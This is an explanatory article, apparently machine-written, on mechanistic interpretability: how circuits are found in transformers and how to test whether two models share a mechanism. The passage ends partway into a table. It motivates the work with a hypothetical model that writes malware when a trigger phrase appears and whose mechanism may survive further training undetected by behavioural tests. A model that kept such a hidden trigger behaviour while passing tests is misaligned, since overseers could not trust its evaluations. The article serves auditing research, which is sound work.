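# Matching circuits across models to test whether they share a mechanism

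## What a circuit is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In this field, a circuit is a small part of a model's computation that researchers hold responsible for one particular behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers match circuits to compare two models by their internal parts as well as their behaviour, testing whether the circuit behind a behaviour in one model has a counterpart in the other.

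The need to match circuits across models is clearest when one model descends from another. Suppose a developer finds that a language model writes working malware whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The developer trains the model further to stop this, or trains a smaller model to imitate the repaired one, and the new model passes the behavioural tests. Passing alone cannot show whether the mechanism that produced the malware is gone or the test prompts failed to activate it, because the tests cover a finite set of inputs and record only outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a main reason to look inside models, though they also warn that explanations from the inside are often incomplete. How incomplete they are depends on how researchers find circuits.

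### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each adds to the stream twice. The layer's attention heads first add information from earlier tokens. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, a small network, then transforms the information already present at that token and adds the result. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

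Components add to the stream without overwriting it. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution with another value and leave the other terms of the sum alone.

Most of the early work used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so "layer 9, head 1", or 9.1 for short, is the second head in the tenth layer.

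Fine-tuning trains a base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) further on a narrower set of data. Layer 9, head 1 of the fine-tuned model began as layer 9, head 1 of the base model, so the two heads are the obvious first candidates for a match. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student often has fewer layers, and its weights may start from random values or from a copy of some of the teacher's layers. If training rewards only matching outputs, the student's layer 4 need not perform the same function as any particular layer in the teacher.

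### Circuits and activation patching

A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges run from each component to every later component that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges together produce the behaviour being studied. Definitions differ on how small it has to be. Hanna and colleagues require the minimal subgraph that preserves the behaviour, whereas *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically claim only to have found a collection of parts that is sufficient for it. This matters for matching because two circuits that are larger than necessary can differ in parts that don't contribute to the behaviour.

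The basic tool for finding circuits is activation patching, and the standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The prompt is "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers usually score the model by the logit difference: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of only 79.7% on the task, presumably because "Mary" there has to beat every other token as well as "John".)

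A patching experiment needs two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) puts it, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. The logit difference is 3.6.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which "Sally" replaces the second "John": "John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". John and Mary are now about equally good answers, and the logit difference is 0.1. Save the output of every component.
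3. Run the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches the head under study, say layer 9, head 9, replace its output with the output saved from the corrupted run. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.
4. Compare. If the logit difference drops from 3.6 to 1.6, the head was carrying much of the information that separates the two prompts. If it stays at 3.6, either the head does not matter here or another component made up for it.

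The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other component.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, with clean activations going into the corrupted run. Corrupting a clean run (noising) shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while restoring a corrupted run (denoising) shows which are enough to bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that reads from A and B, in two arrangements that both occur in real transformers. In the first, C needs both inputs. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses both components, but noising finds them. In the second, either input is enough for C, and the results are reversed.

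The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching only finds parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so that Mary gives John the drink, patching traces the value and position of the indirect object. If it replaces all the names with three unrelated ones, patching picks up everything relevant to the task. Neither corruption reveals a component that only registers "the answer is a person's name", because that stays true in both prompts. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to use the same corruption on each, since different corruptions isolate different parts of the computation.

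Plain patching changes everything downstream of the component, so it cannot separate the component's direct influence on another component from influence that passes through a third. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the replaced output only to chosen targets. This measures the effect of an edge rather than a node.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes by using path patching to work backwards from the logits. The circuit identifies the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

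On the example prompt, duplicate-token heads (including 0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal in a different way. In general, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. It relies on previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11), which have already copied information about each token to the next position. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) use this signal to reduce the attention that the name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) give to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to the earlier names, mostly "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output.

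Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles individually. When they fed names directly through the weights of the name movers, each head put the input name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also split the information the S-inhibition heads transmit into the repeated name's identity and its position, and found that position had more than twice as much effect on the logit difference as identity.

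The circuit also includes two other classes of head. Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers do little until something disables the regular ones. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit contains no MLP blocks because the study did not look for them. Knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first destroys the behaviour, but the paper does not determine their role.

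### Faithfulness

A proposed circuit needs a test, and the usual one is faithfulness. The researcher leaves the circuit's own components running on the clean prompt, replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

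faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure, such as the logit difference; M is the full model; C is the model with only the circuit intact; and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component replaced. The score is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit.

To continue the invented example, suppose the logit difference is 3.6 for the full model, 0.1 for the empty circuit, and 2.9 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model. This may well happen if the circuit leaves out the negative name movers, because those heads reduce the logit difference.

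Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they measure a slightly different quantity. They compare the two logit differences directly, without subtracting an empty circuit, and replace the outside components with their average activations over prompts with three unrelated names. Such choices can change conclusions. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, cite earlier work in which changing the replacement value (zeros, averages or activations from another prompt) reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Larger circuits also usually score higher, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and report the area under the resulting curve.

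A circuit can also be highly faithful and still miss a backup mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task, each is perfectly faithful on its own, and a researcher who finds one may never look for the other. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then checking whether performance fell equally in both. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, 87% of the model's original score. The best-studied circuit in the field is therefore faithful but incomplete. This matters to an auditor because further training could disable the known circuit and leave its backup working.

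### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes the second circuit that later work keeps returning to. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. The researchers measured performance as the total probability of the endings above 32 minus that of the rest. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that a component running on them favours any year after 01 and no longer excludes the years between 01 and 32.

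The circuit has two stages. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, including 9.1, attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison there. The blocks in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of exactly the years after the start year, and the block in layer 11 favours roughly the first fifty of them.

With the rest of the model running on corrupted prompts, the circuit retained 89.5% of the original performance. The reverse experiment corrupted the circuit and left everything else clean. The measure fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to impossible end years than to possible ones. This second result strengthens the evidence by showing that the circuit is necessary as well as nearly sufficient. The known IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads, while the greater-than circuit's essential computation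 happens in MLP blocks. This contrast is useful for testing matching methods, because a method that handles one kind of circuit well may handle the other badly. Researchers can look for both kinds in DistilGPT-2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2.

### Automating the search

Both circuits took a great deal of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common workflow as three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a measure, choose the level of detail for the graph, and patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with its corrupted version and measures how much further the model's output probabilities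 move from the original ones. ACDC permanently deletes the edge if this extra shift is below a threshold, and keeps it otherwise.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit researchers had already found by hand. ACDC is less dependable than this result suggests, because users can set the threshold freely and the method never restores a deleted edge. In one experiment by Conmy and colleagues, the order of testing also affected the result. They say that the method is not robust and fails at some settings. It is also slow because it runs a separate forward pass for each edge.

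Attribution patching removes most of that cost by estimating what patching would do. The version for edges is edge attribution patching, or EAP. Take an edge from component u to component v. Let a be the output of u on the clean prompt and a′ its output on the corrupted one. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as that input changes. The loss here is just the performance measure with its sign reversed. Then

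estimated effect of corrupting the edge ≈ (a′ − a) · g

The formula multiplies the size of the change by the model's sensitivity to it. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations and a single backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to score every edge in the model. However, the formula is a linear approximation around the clean prompt, and a neural network's response is seldom linear. If the loss is flat at the clean prompt, g is close to zero and the edge gets a low score, even if corrupting it would wreck the behaviour.

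Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which borrows an older technique, integrated gradients. It measures g at several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs and uses the average:

estimated effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

An edge now gets some credit if it matters at any point between the two prompts. Five blends were enough in practice. The researchers then built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, aiming to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges. EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits on many of the six tasks, although circuits from exact patching still sometimes beat both. The circuits from both methods shared most of their nodes with the hand-made reference circuits yet differed in faithfulness, so a close match in nodes does not show that two circuits work equally well.

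### Attribution graphs

The nodes in all these methods are attention heads and MLP blocks. A whole MLP block is a very coarse unit, and even single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of features, each ideally representing one recognisable concept. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes in its short history of the subject that this adds so many nodes that patching them one at a time becomes impractical. That problem pushed the field towards attribution graphs.

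*Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs, builds a replacement model by swapping the MLP blocks for a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the method then computes how strongly each active feature directly affects each later feature and each candidate output token, with the attention patterns held fixed. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its users can set a feature to a new value to check that the output responds as the graph predicts.

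An attribution graph needs no corrupted prompt, and people can often read it because its nodes correspond to concepts. However, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The original graphs did not explain the attention patterns, though Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to explain them in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A deeper problem is that the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the real one. Comparing two models makes this worse, because each may need its own transcoder, and differences between the transcoders then mix with differences between the models.

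### What researchers use in 2026

Researchers now use the hand-built circuits of 2022 and 2023 mainly as reference cases, and usually find new circuits with gradient-based scoring. The library by Seth and colleagues offers thirteen discovery algorithms, six of which they have tested on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They recommend EAP-IG as the default. ACDC is also among the six, but it requires much more computation. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods and methods that use gradient descent to learn which parts of the graph a model can do without. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied the EAP family because it is so widely used, and found that small changes in data or settings can produce very different circuits.

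EAP-IG and similar methods usually average over a dataset and return one circuit for a task, while an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Barez and colleagues call these task-level and query-level circuits. An auditor with a few hundred examples of an unsafe behaviour would start with a task-level circuit, and one with a single alarming transcript would start with a query-level circuit.

Model size still limits circuit discovery. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, observe that most direct circuit discovery is still done on models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, with a study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla as a notable exception. In their experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, they score only nodes, which leaves a few hundred to about a thousand candidates per model. This is far fewer than the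 number of edges in even GPT-2 small, which has more than 32,000, but a list of important nodes does not show which components feed into which.

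## Deciding what would count as the same mechanism

Suppose an auditor has found a circuit for the same behaviour in each of two models. The claim that the models share a mechanism can still mean several things, and an experiment that refutes one version of the claim may not refute the others.

| Claim about the two models | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | An input on which they answer differently |
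| Similar representations | Failure to predict one model's activations on new inputs from a linear transformation of the other's |
| Same named components | A component, such as head 9.1, that matters for the behaviour in one model and not in the other |
| Same wiring under some pairing | No pairing of nodes makes the edges agree better than the best pairing between randomised graphs |
| Interchangeable parts | The behaviour changes when a part from one model replaces its partner in the other |
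| Same algorithm | An intermediate quantity that one model computes and uses and the other does not |

The claims in the list run roughly from weak to strong, but a later one does not always imply the earlier ones. Two models can carry out the same algorithm with different wiring, or compute different things with the same wiring.

### Where the claims come apart

Models can produce the same outputs through very different computations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four of which sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must include them all. They generated 100 variants of each procedure, and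 all 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the models that sort from those that look for duplicates.

Similar representations are a stronger finding, but they don't show that two models compute or use those representations in the same way. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring patches of an image, and vision transformers, which use attention. These image classifiers compute noticeably different features in their early layers, but their later representations become similar. An activation can also contain information that no later component uses, so two models can represent the same thing even if only one of them relies on it.

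Component names can mislead too. A transformer layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order has no effect. If someone renumbered the heads in every layer of GPT-2 small, the model would compute exactly what it did before, but comparing its heads with the original's by name would show mostly mismatches. A search for the best pairing would find a perfect match. Conversely, networks with the same wiring can compute different functions. The same opinion article describes a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output that computes AND, OR or exclusive-or depending only on its weights.

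Models can also implement the same algorithm with different numbers of components. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work on Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes. All the Pythia models in that work solve the IOI task by the same procedure, but the larger ones use more components, so a strict one-to-one pairing would leave some unmatched. The Pythia circuit also differs from GPT-2's circuit for the same task.

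### Exclusive-or, computed in two ways

The exclusive-or (XOR) of A and B is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let circuit P compute it as (A or B) and not (A and B), and let circuit Q compute it as (A and not B) or (B and not A). Each circuit has two inputs, two intermediate gates that both read both inputs, and an output that reads both gates. Their outputs and their wiring therefore match. Their gates take these values:

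| A | B | P: A or B | P: A and B | Q: A and not B | Q: B and not A | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The representations do not match. P's gates have the same values in the second and third rows, so they don't indicate which input was on. Q's gates do, but they have the same values in the first and last rows. So no function, linear or otherwise, can turn P's gate values into Q's, or Q's into P's.

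The individual gates are not interchangeable either. If Q's gate "A and not B" replaces P's gate "A or B", P wrongly outputs 0 when only B is on. Each of the eight possible single-gate swaps, four in each direction, produces a wrong answer on at least one of the four inputs. But replacing all of P with Q changes nothing downstream, because their outputs are always the same. A claim that parts are interchangeable therefore has to specify which parts.

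An auditor who patches activations within each circuit could still miss the difference. Suppose the clean input is A = B = 1 and the corrupted one is A = 1, B = 0. In P, patching "A and B" flips the output and patching "A or B" does nothing. In Q, patching "A and not B" flips the output and patching the other gate does nothing. Each circuit seems to have one gate that matters and one that doesn't, which wrongly suggests that the gates correspond. The difference appears when the clean input is A = 1, B = 0 and the corrupted one is A = 0, B = 1. Neither of P's gates changes value, so patching has no effect, but in Q, patching "A and not B" turns the output from 1 to 0.

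### Many circuits and many algorithms

In this example the algorithms are known in advance, but in a trained network researchers have to infer them, and the evidence may fit more than one. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit.

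They searched both from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they ran each sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In the second search, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions just as the formula's intermediate steps would. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a combined total of 159 ways.

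As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, though the effect levelled off after about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

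These totals probably overstate the problem for an auditor, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and the location doesn't always matter. But they also found that one circuit can support several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Extracting one circuit from each of two models and checking whether they agree is therefore informative only if we also measure how much two circuits for the same behaviour differ within a single model. If the extracted circuits differ, both models may still contain both of them, and even when they agree, either model may contain others that the search did not return.

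Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. For an auditor, the answer depends on the claim. One working circuit is enough to show that a dangerous mechanism is present, but showing that the mechanism is gone is much harder because the auditor has to rule out every circuit that could produce the behaviour.

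Real language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits with a method that learns which edges to keep, adding a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier search. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either circuit, was 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 edges when the penalty was removed.

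The number of different circuits a search finds depends partly on how strict the test is. These circuits only had to rank two names correctly, and the search could use any subgraph that did so with all other edges set to zero. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, which also learns which edges to keep. When it optimised only for the task, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064. When it had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34. The stricter requirement narrowed the range of circuits but did not identify a single one. Chen and colleagues conclude that discovered circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is one of many ways to produce the behaviour.

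### Shared parts and shared function

Overlap counts the parts two circuits have in common. Cross-task faithfulness measures how faithful the circuit found for one task is when run on another. In the 2024 paper that introduced EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues compared the two measures in GPT-2 small. The circuits for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming a category ("diamonds, and other") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had only slightly more overlap, at 0.64, but transferred well both ways.

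Node overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, so overlap is informative, especially when circuits share almost nothing or almost everything. But even high overlap can mislead. One circuit contained 90% of the known IOI nodes and had a faithfulness of zero. Faithfulness depends heavily on which parts are missing. Hanna and colleagues note that the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial but counts the same as any other edge in the overlap score.

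The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about how a model is organised. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a division like the one some neuroscientists propose in the human brain, between a language network and the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. They studied five language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, comparing five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional ones, such as IOI and greater-than.

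Edge overlap barely separated formal tasks from functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 both between functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Much of the overlap came from the MLP blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit. Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups better. Its median was 0.11 among formal tasks and 0.14 among functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which task's circuit was tested on the other. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. The effect is small, since a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The grouping became clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole nodes and with single neurons.

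Hanna and colleagues defend cross-task faithfulness as a measure of similarity because a circuit scores well by including the components that matter most to the other task. They acknowledge that leaving out components such as the negative name movers can also raise a circuit's score, as it can with ordinary faithfulness. An auditor who wants to know whether two mechanisms are the same would therefore do well to report both measures.

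### One task name, several mechanisms

Comparing circuits by task assumes that each task has one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. They wrote 32 variants that changed the wording, complexity or vocabulary but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly on, and ran each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain.

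Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms. In all three models, circuits failed to transfer in either direction between IOI prompts with ordinary names and IOI prompts with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names reached a faithfulness of 0.56 on the prompts with labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. On the prompts with names, the circuit for labels reached 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names.

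Average edge overlap between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what had changed. Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, while the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48. Random sets of edges had an overlap of 0.026. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of 0.58, so even circuits for the same task in the same model are far from identical.

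The seven failures are not equally convincing. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the third object in a list scored 0.39 on recalling the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth position's own circuit. In another pair, one of the two shortfalls was 5.9 percentage points against a threshold of 5.3. The threshold allows only for variation in the test prompts, not for the instability of circuit discovery, which may account for some of the smaller failures.

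A faithfulness score doesn't show whether a dataset mixes mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither could perform the other task. Rai and colleagues then ran circuit discovery on an equal mix of both tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges were in one or both of the separate circuits. Anyone who saw only that circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. An auditor's "malware circuit" could be a similar mixture. It is safer to divide the prompts into the same types for both models and compare the circuits for each type.

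### Likeness by descent and likeness by convergence

Biologists distinguish two reasons why animals have similar parts. In homology, the parts come from a common ancestor. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* gives the example of two brain regions with closely related structures, the zebrafish's optic tectum and the human superior colliculus. In convergence, separate lineages evolve similar solutions, as with the wings of birds and insects. The article applies these terms to network architectures as an analogy, since networks have no biological inheritance. Fine-tuning is a closer parallel to homology, because the fine-tuned model inherits its base model's weights.

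A base model and its fine-tuned version should therefore look alike, so resemblance is weak evidence that they still work the same way. A head can keep most of its weights and its connections to other components after it has stopped contributing to a behaviour, just as a bat's wing and a human hand have corresponding bones but different uses. To learn whether the fine-tuned model still uses the old mechanism, an auditor has to test whether the inherited parts still have the same function.

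The heads of two separately trained models have no known pairing, so the auditor must first find out which parts correspond. If the best pairing is much closer than the best pairing between randomised circuits of the same size, then something about the task, the training data or the architecture has probably led both models to the same solution. Separately trained models sometimes converge in this way, but not reliably. According to earlier work cited by Sun and Toneva, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI trained separately, use the same IOI circuit, while the Pythia models use a different one.

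A distilled model can resemble its teacher because it started with layers copied from the teacher, which is inheritance, or because it grew similar while training from random weights, which is convergence. An overlap score that would be surprising after a random start would be unremarkable after copying, so an auditor needs to know how the student was initialized before interpreting a match.

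## Extracting comparable circuits and measuring their noise

Two extracted circuits can differ because the models work differently, because the researcher used different settings, or because extraction is noisy. Using identical settings for both models rules out the second explanation. Extracting several circuits from each model shows how large the noise is. A difference between the circuits is evidence of a difference between the models only if it exceeds this noise.

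### Settings to fix before examining either model

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper on borrowing tools from network neuroscience (the study of brains as graphs), uses the term "graph contract" for a written list of such settings. Its argument is that a transformer has no single graph, because each choice of components, prompts and edge measure produces a different one. Without a contract, a finding such as "fine-tuning made the graph more modular" may only reflect the preprocessing. The paper reports no transformer experiments, so it offers no evidence on which settings matter most. A contract for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version on the IOI task might look like this:

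| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Node type | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Prompts | The same 1,000 prompts for both models, with each sentence template equally common |
| Corruption | A third name replaces the second "John" |
| Edge measure | EAP-IG score for the logit difference, averaged over prompts |
| Sign and direction | Edges run from earlier to later components; positive and negative edges stay separate |
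| Density | The 200 highest-scoring edges in each model |
| Null model | Random circuits with the same number of edges between each pair of layers |

Most methods rank edges by the absolute size of their effect, so an edge's sign can easily be lost. If fine-tuning turned an edge that promotes malware into one that suppresses it just as strongly, a comparison of unsigned edges would count it as unchanged. Using a neuroscience measure that assumes undirected edges also discards direction, meaning which component feeds into which.

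Circuits with different numbers of edges cannot overlap fully. A circuit of 200 edges and one of 400 have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.5, even if the smaller lies inside the larger. Giving both circuits the same number of edges avoids this, but one may then be less faithful than the other, particularly if its model spreads the task over more components. It therefore helps to report the faithfulness of both and repeat the comparison at several sizes.

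Details that methods sections rarely include can also affect the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many attention heads had exactly the same score, and the high overlap between two models' top heads depended on whether the software broke these ties in a fixed order or at random.

The faithfulness test also needs fixing. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the search never selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compares this with a stricter test that keeps only the selected edges. For the edges common to all the paper's experimental conditions, the lenient test gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher than the stricter one.

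### Jaccard overlap and its chance level

To find the chance level of the Jaccard overlap (shared edges divided by the edges found in either circuit), suppose a model has |E| edges and each circuit consists of k edges picked at random. Each edge in the first circuit has a probability of k/|E| of being in the second, so on average they share k²/|E| edges. Together they contain 2k − k²/|E| different edges. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives, to a close approximation,

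chance overlap = k / (2|E| − k)

For 200 edges out of GPT-2 small's 32,491, this is 200 / (64,982 − 200) = 0.0031, or about 1.2 shared edges.

Exceeding the chance level is a very low standard. Two 200-edge circuits that share 15 edges have an overlap of 0.039, more than twelve times the chance level, yet each has 185 edges that the other lacks.

The formula also assumes that every edge is equally likely to be selected, which is far from true. In their 2026 variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small under varying settings, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Two random circuits of 50 edges have a chance overlap of 0.0008 if drawn from all the model's edges, and 0.057 if drawn only from those 464. For similar reasons, circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap well above chance. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.11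 between circuits for formal and functional tasks. An overlap of 0.1 between circuits from two models may therefore show only that both models are transformers and that the researcher searched them with the same method.

A stricter null model preserves more of the circuit's structure. *A Path Already Walked* recommends keeping the architecture, density, layer order and number of connections per node. A circuit extracted from the second model for an unrelated task is also a useful check.

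Chance overlap can also be very high, so high overlap alone doesn't show that extraction is stable. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, repeated extraction from one model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the version of the model with 75% sparsity. Chance overlap is this high when circuits contain most of the available edges. For example, two random sets that each contain 86% of the candidate edges overlap by about 0.75.

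### How much circuits vary within one model

The noise floor is how much circuits from the same model differ when only the data sample or the analyst's settings change. Méloux and colleagues measured it for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

They varied the data in three ways. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. The other two ways were to use new datasets of the same kind and to paraphrase the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between circuits from the same model.

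| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
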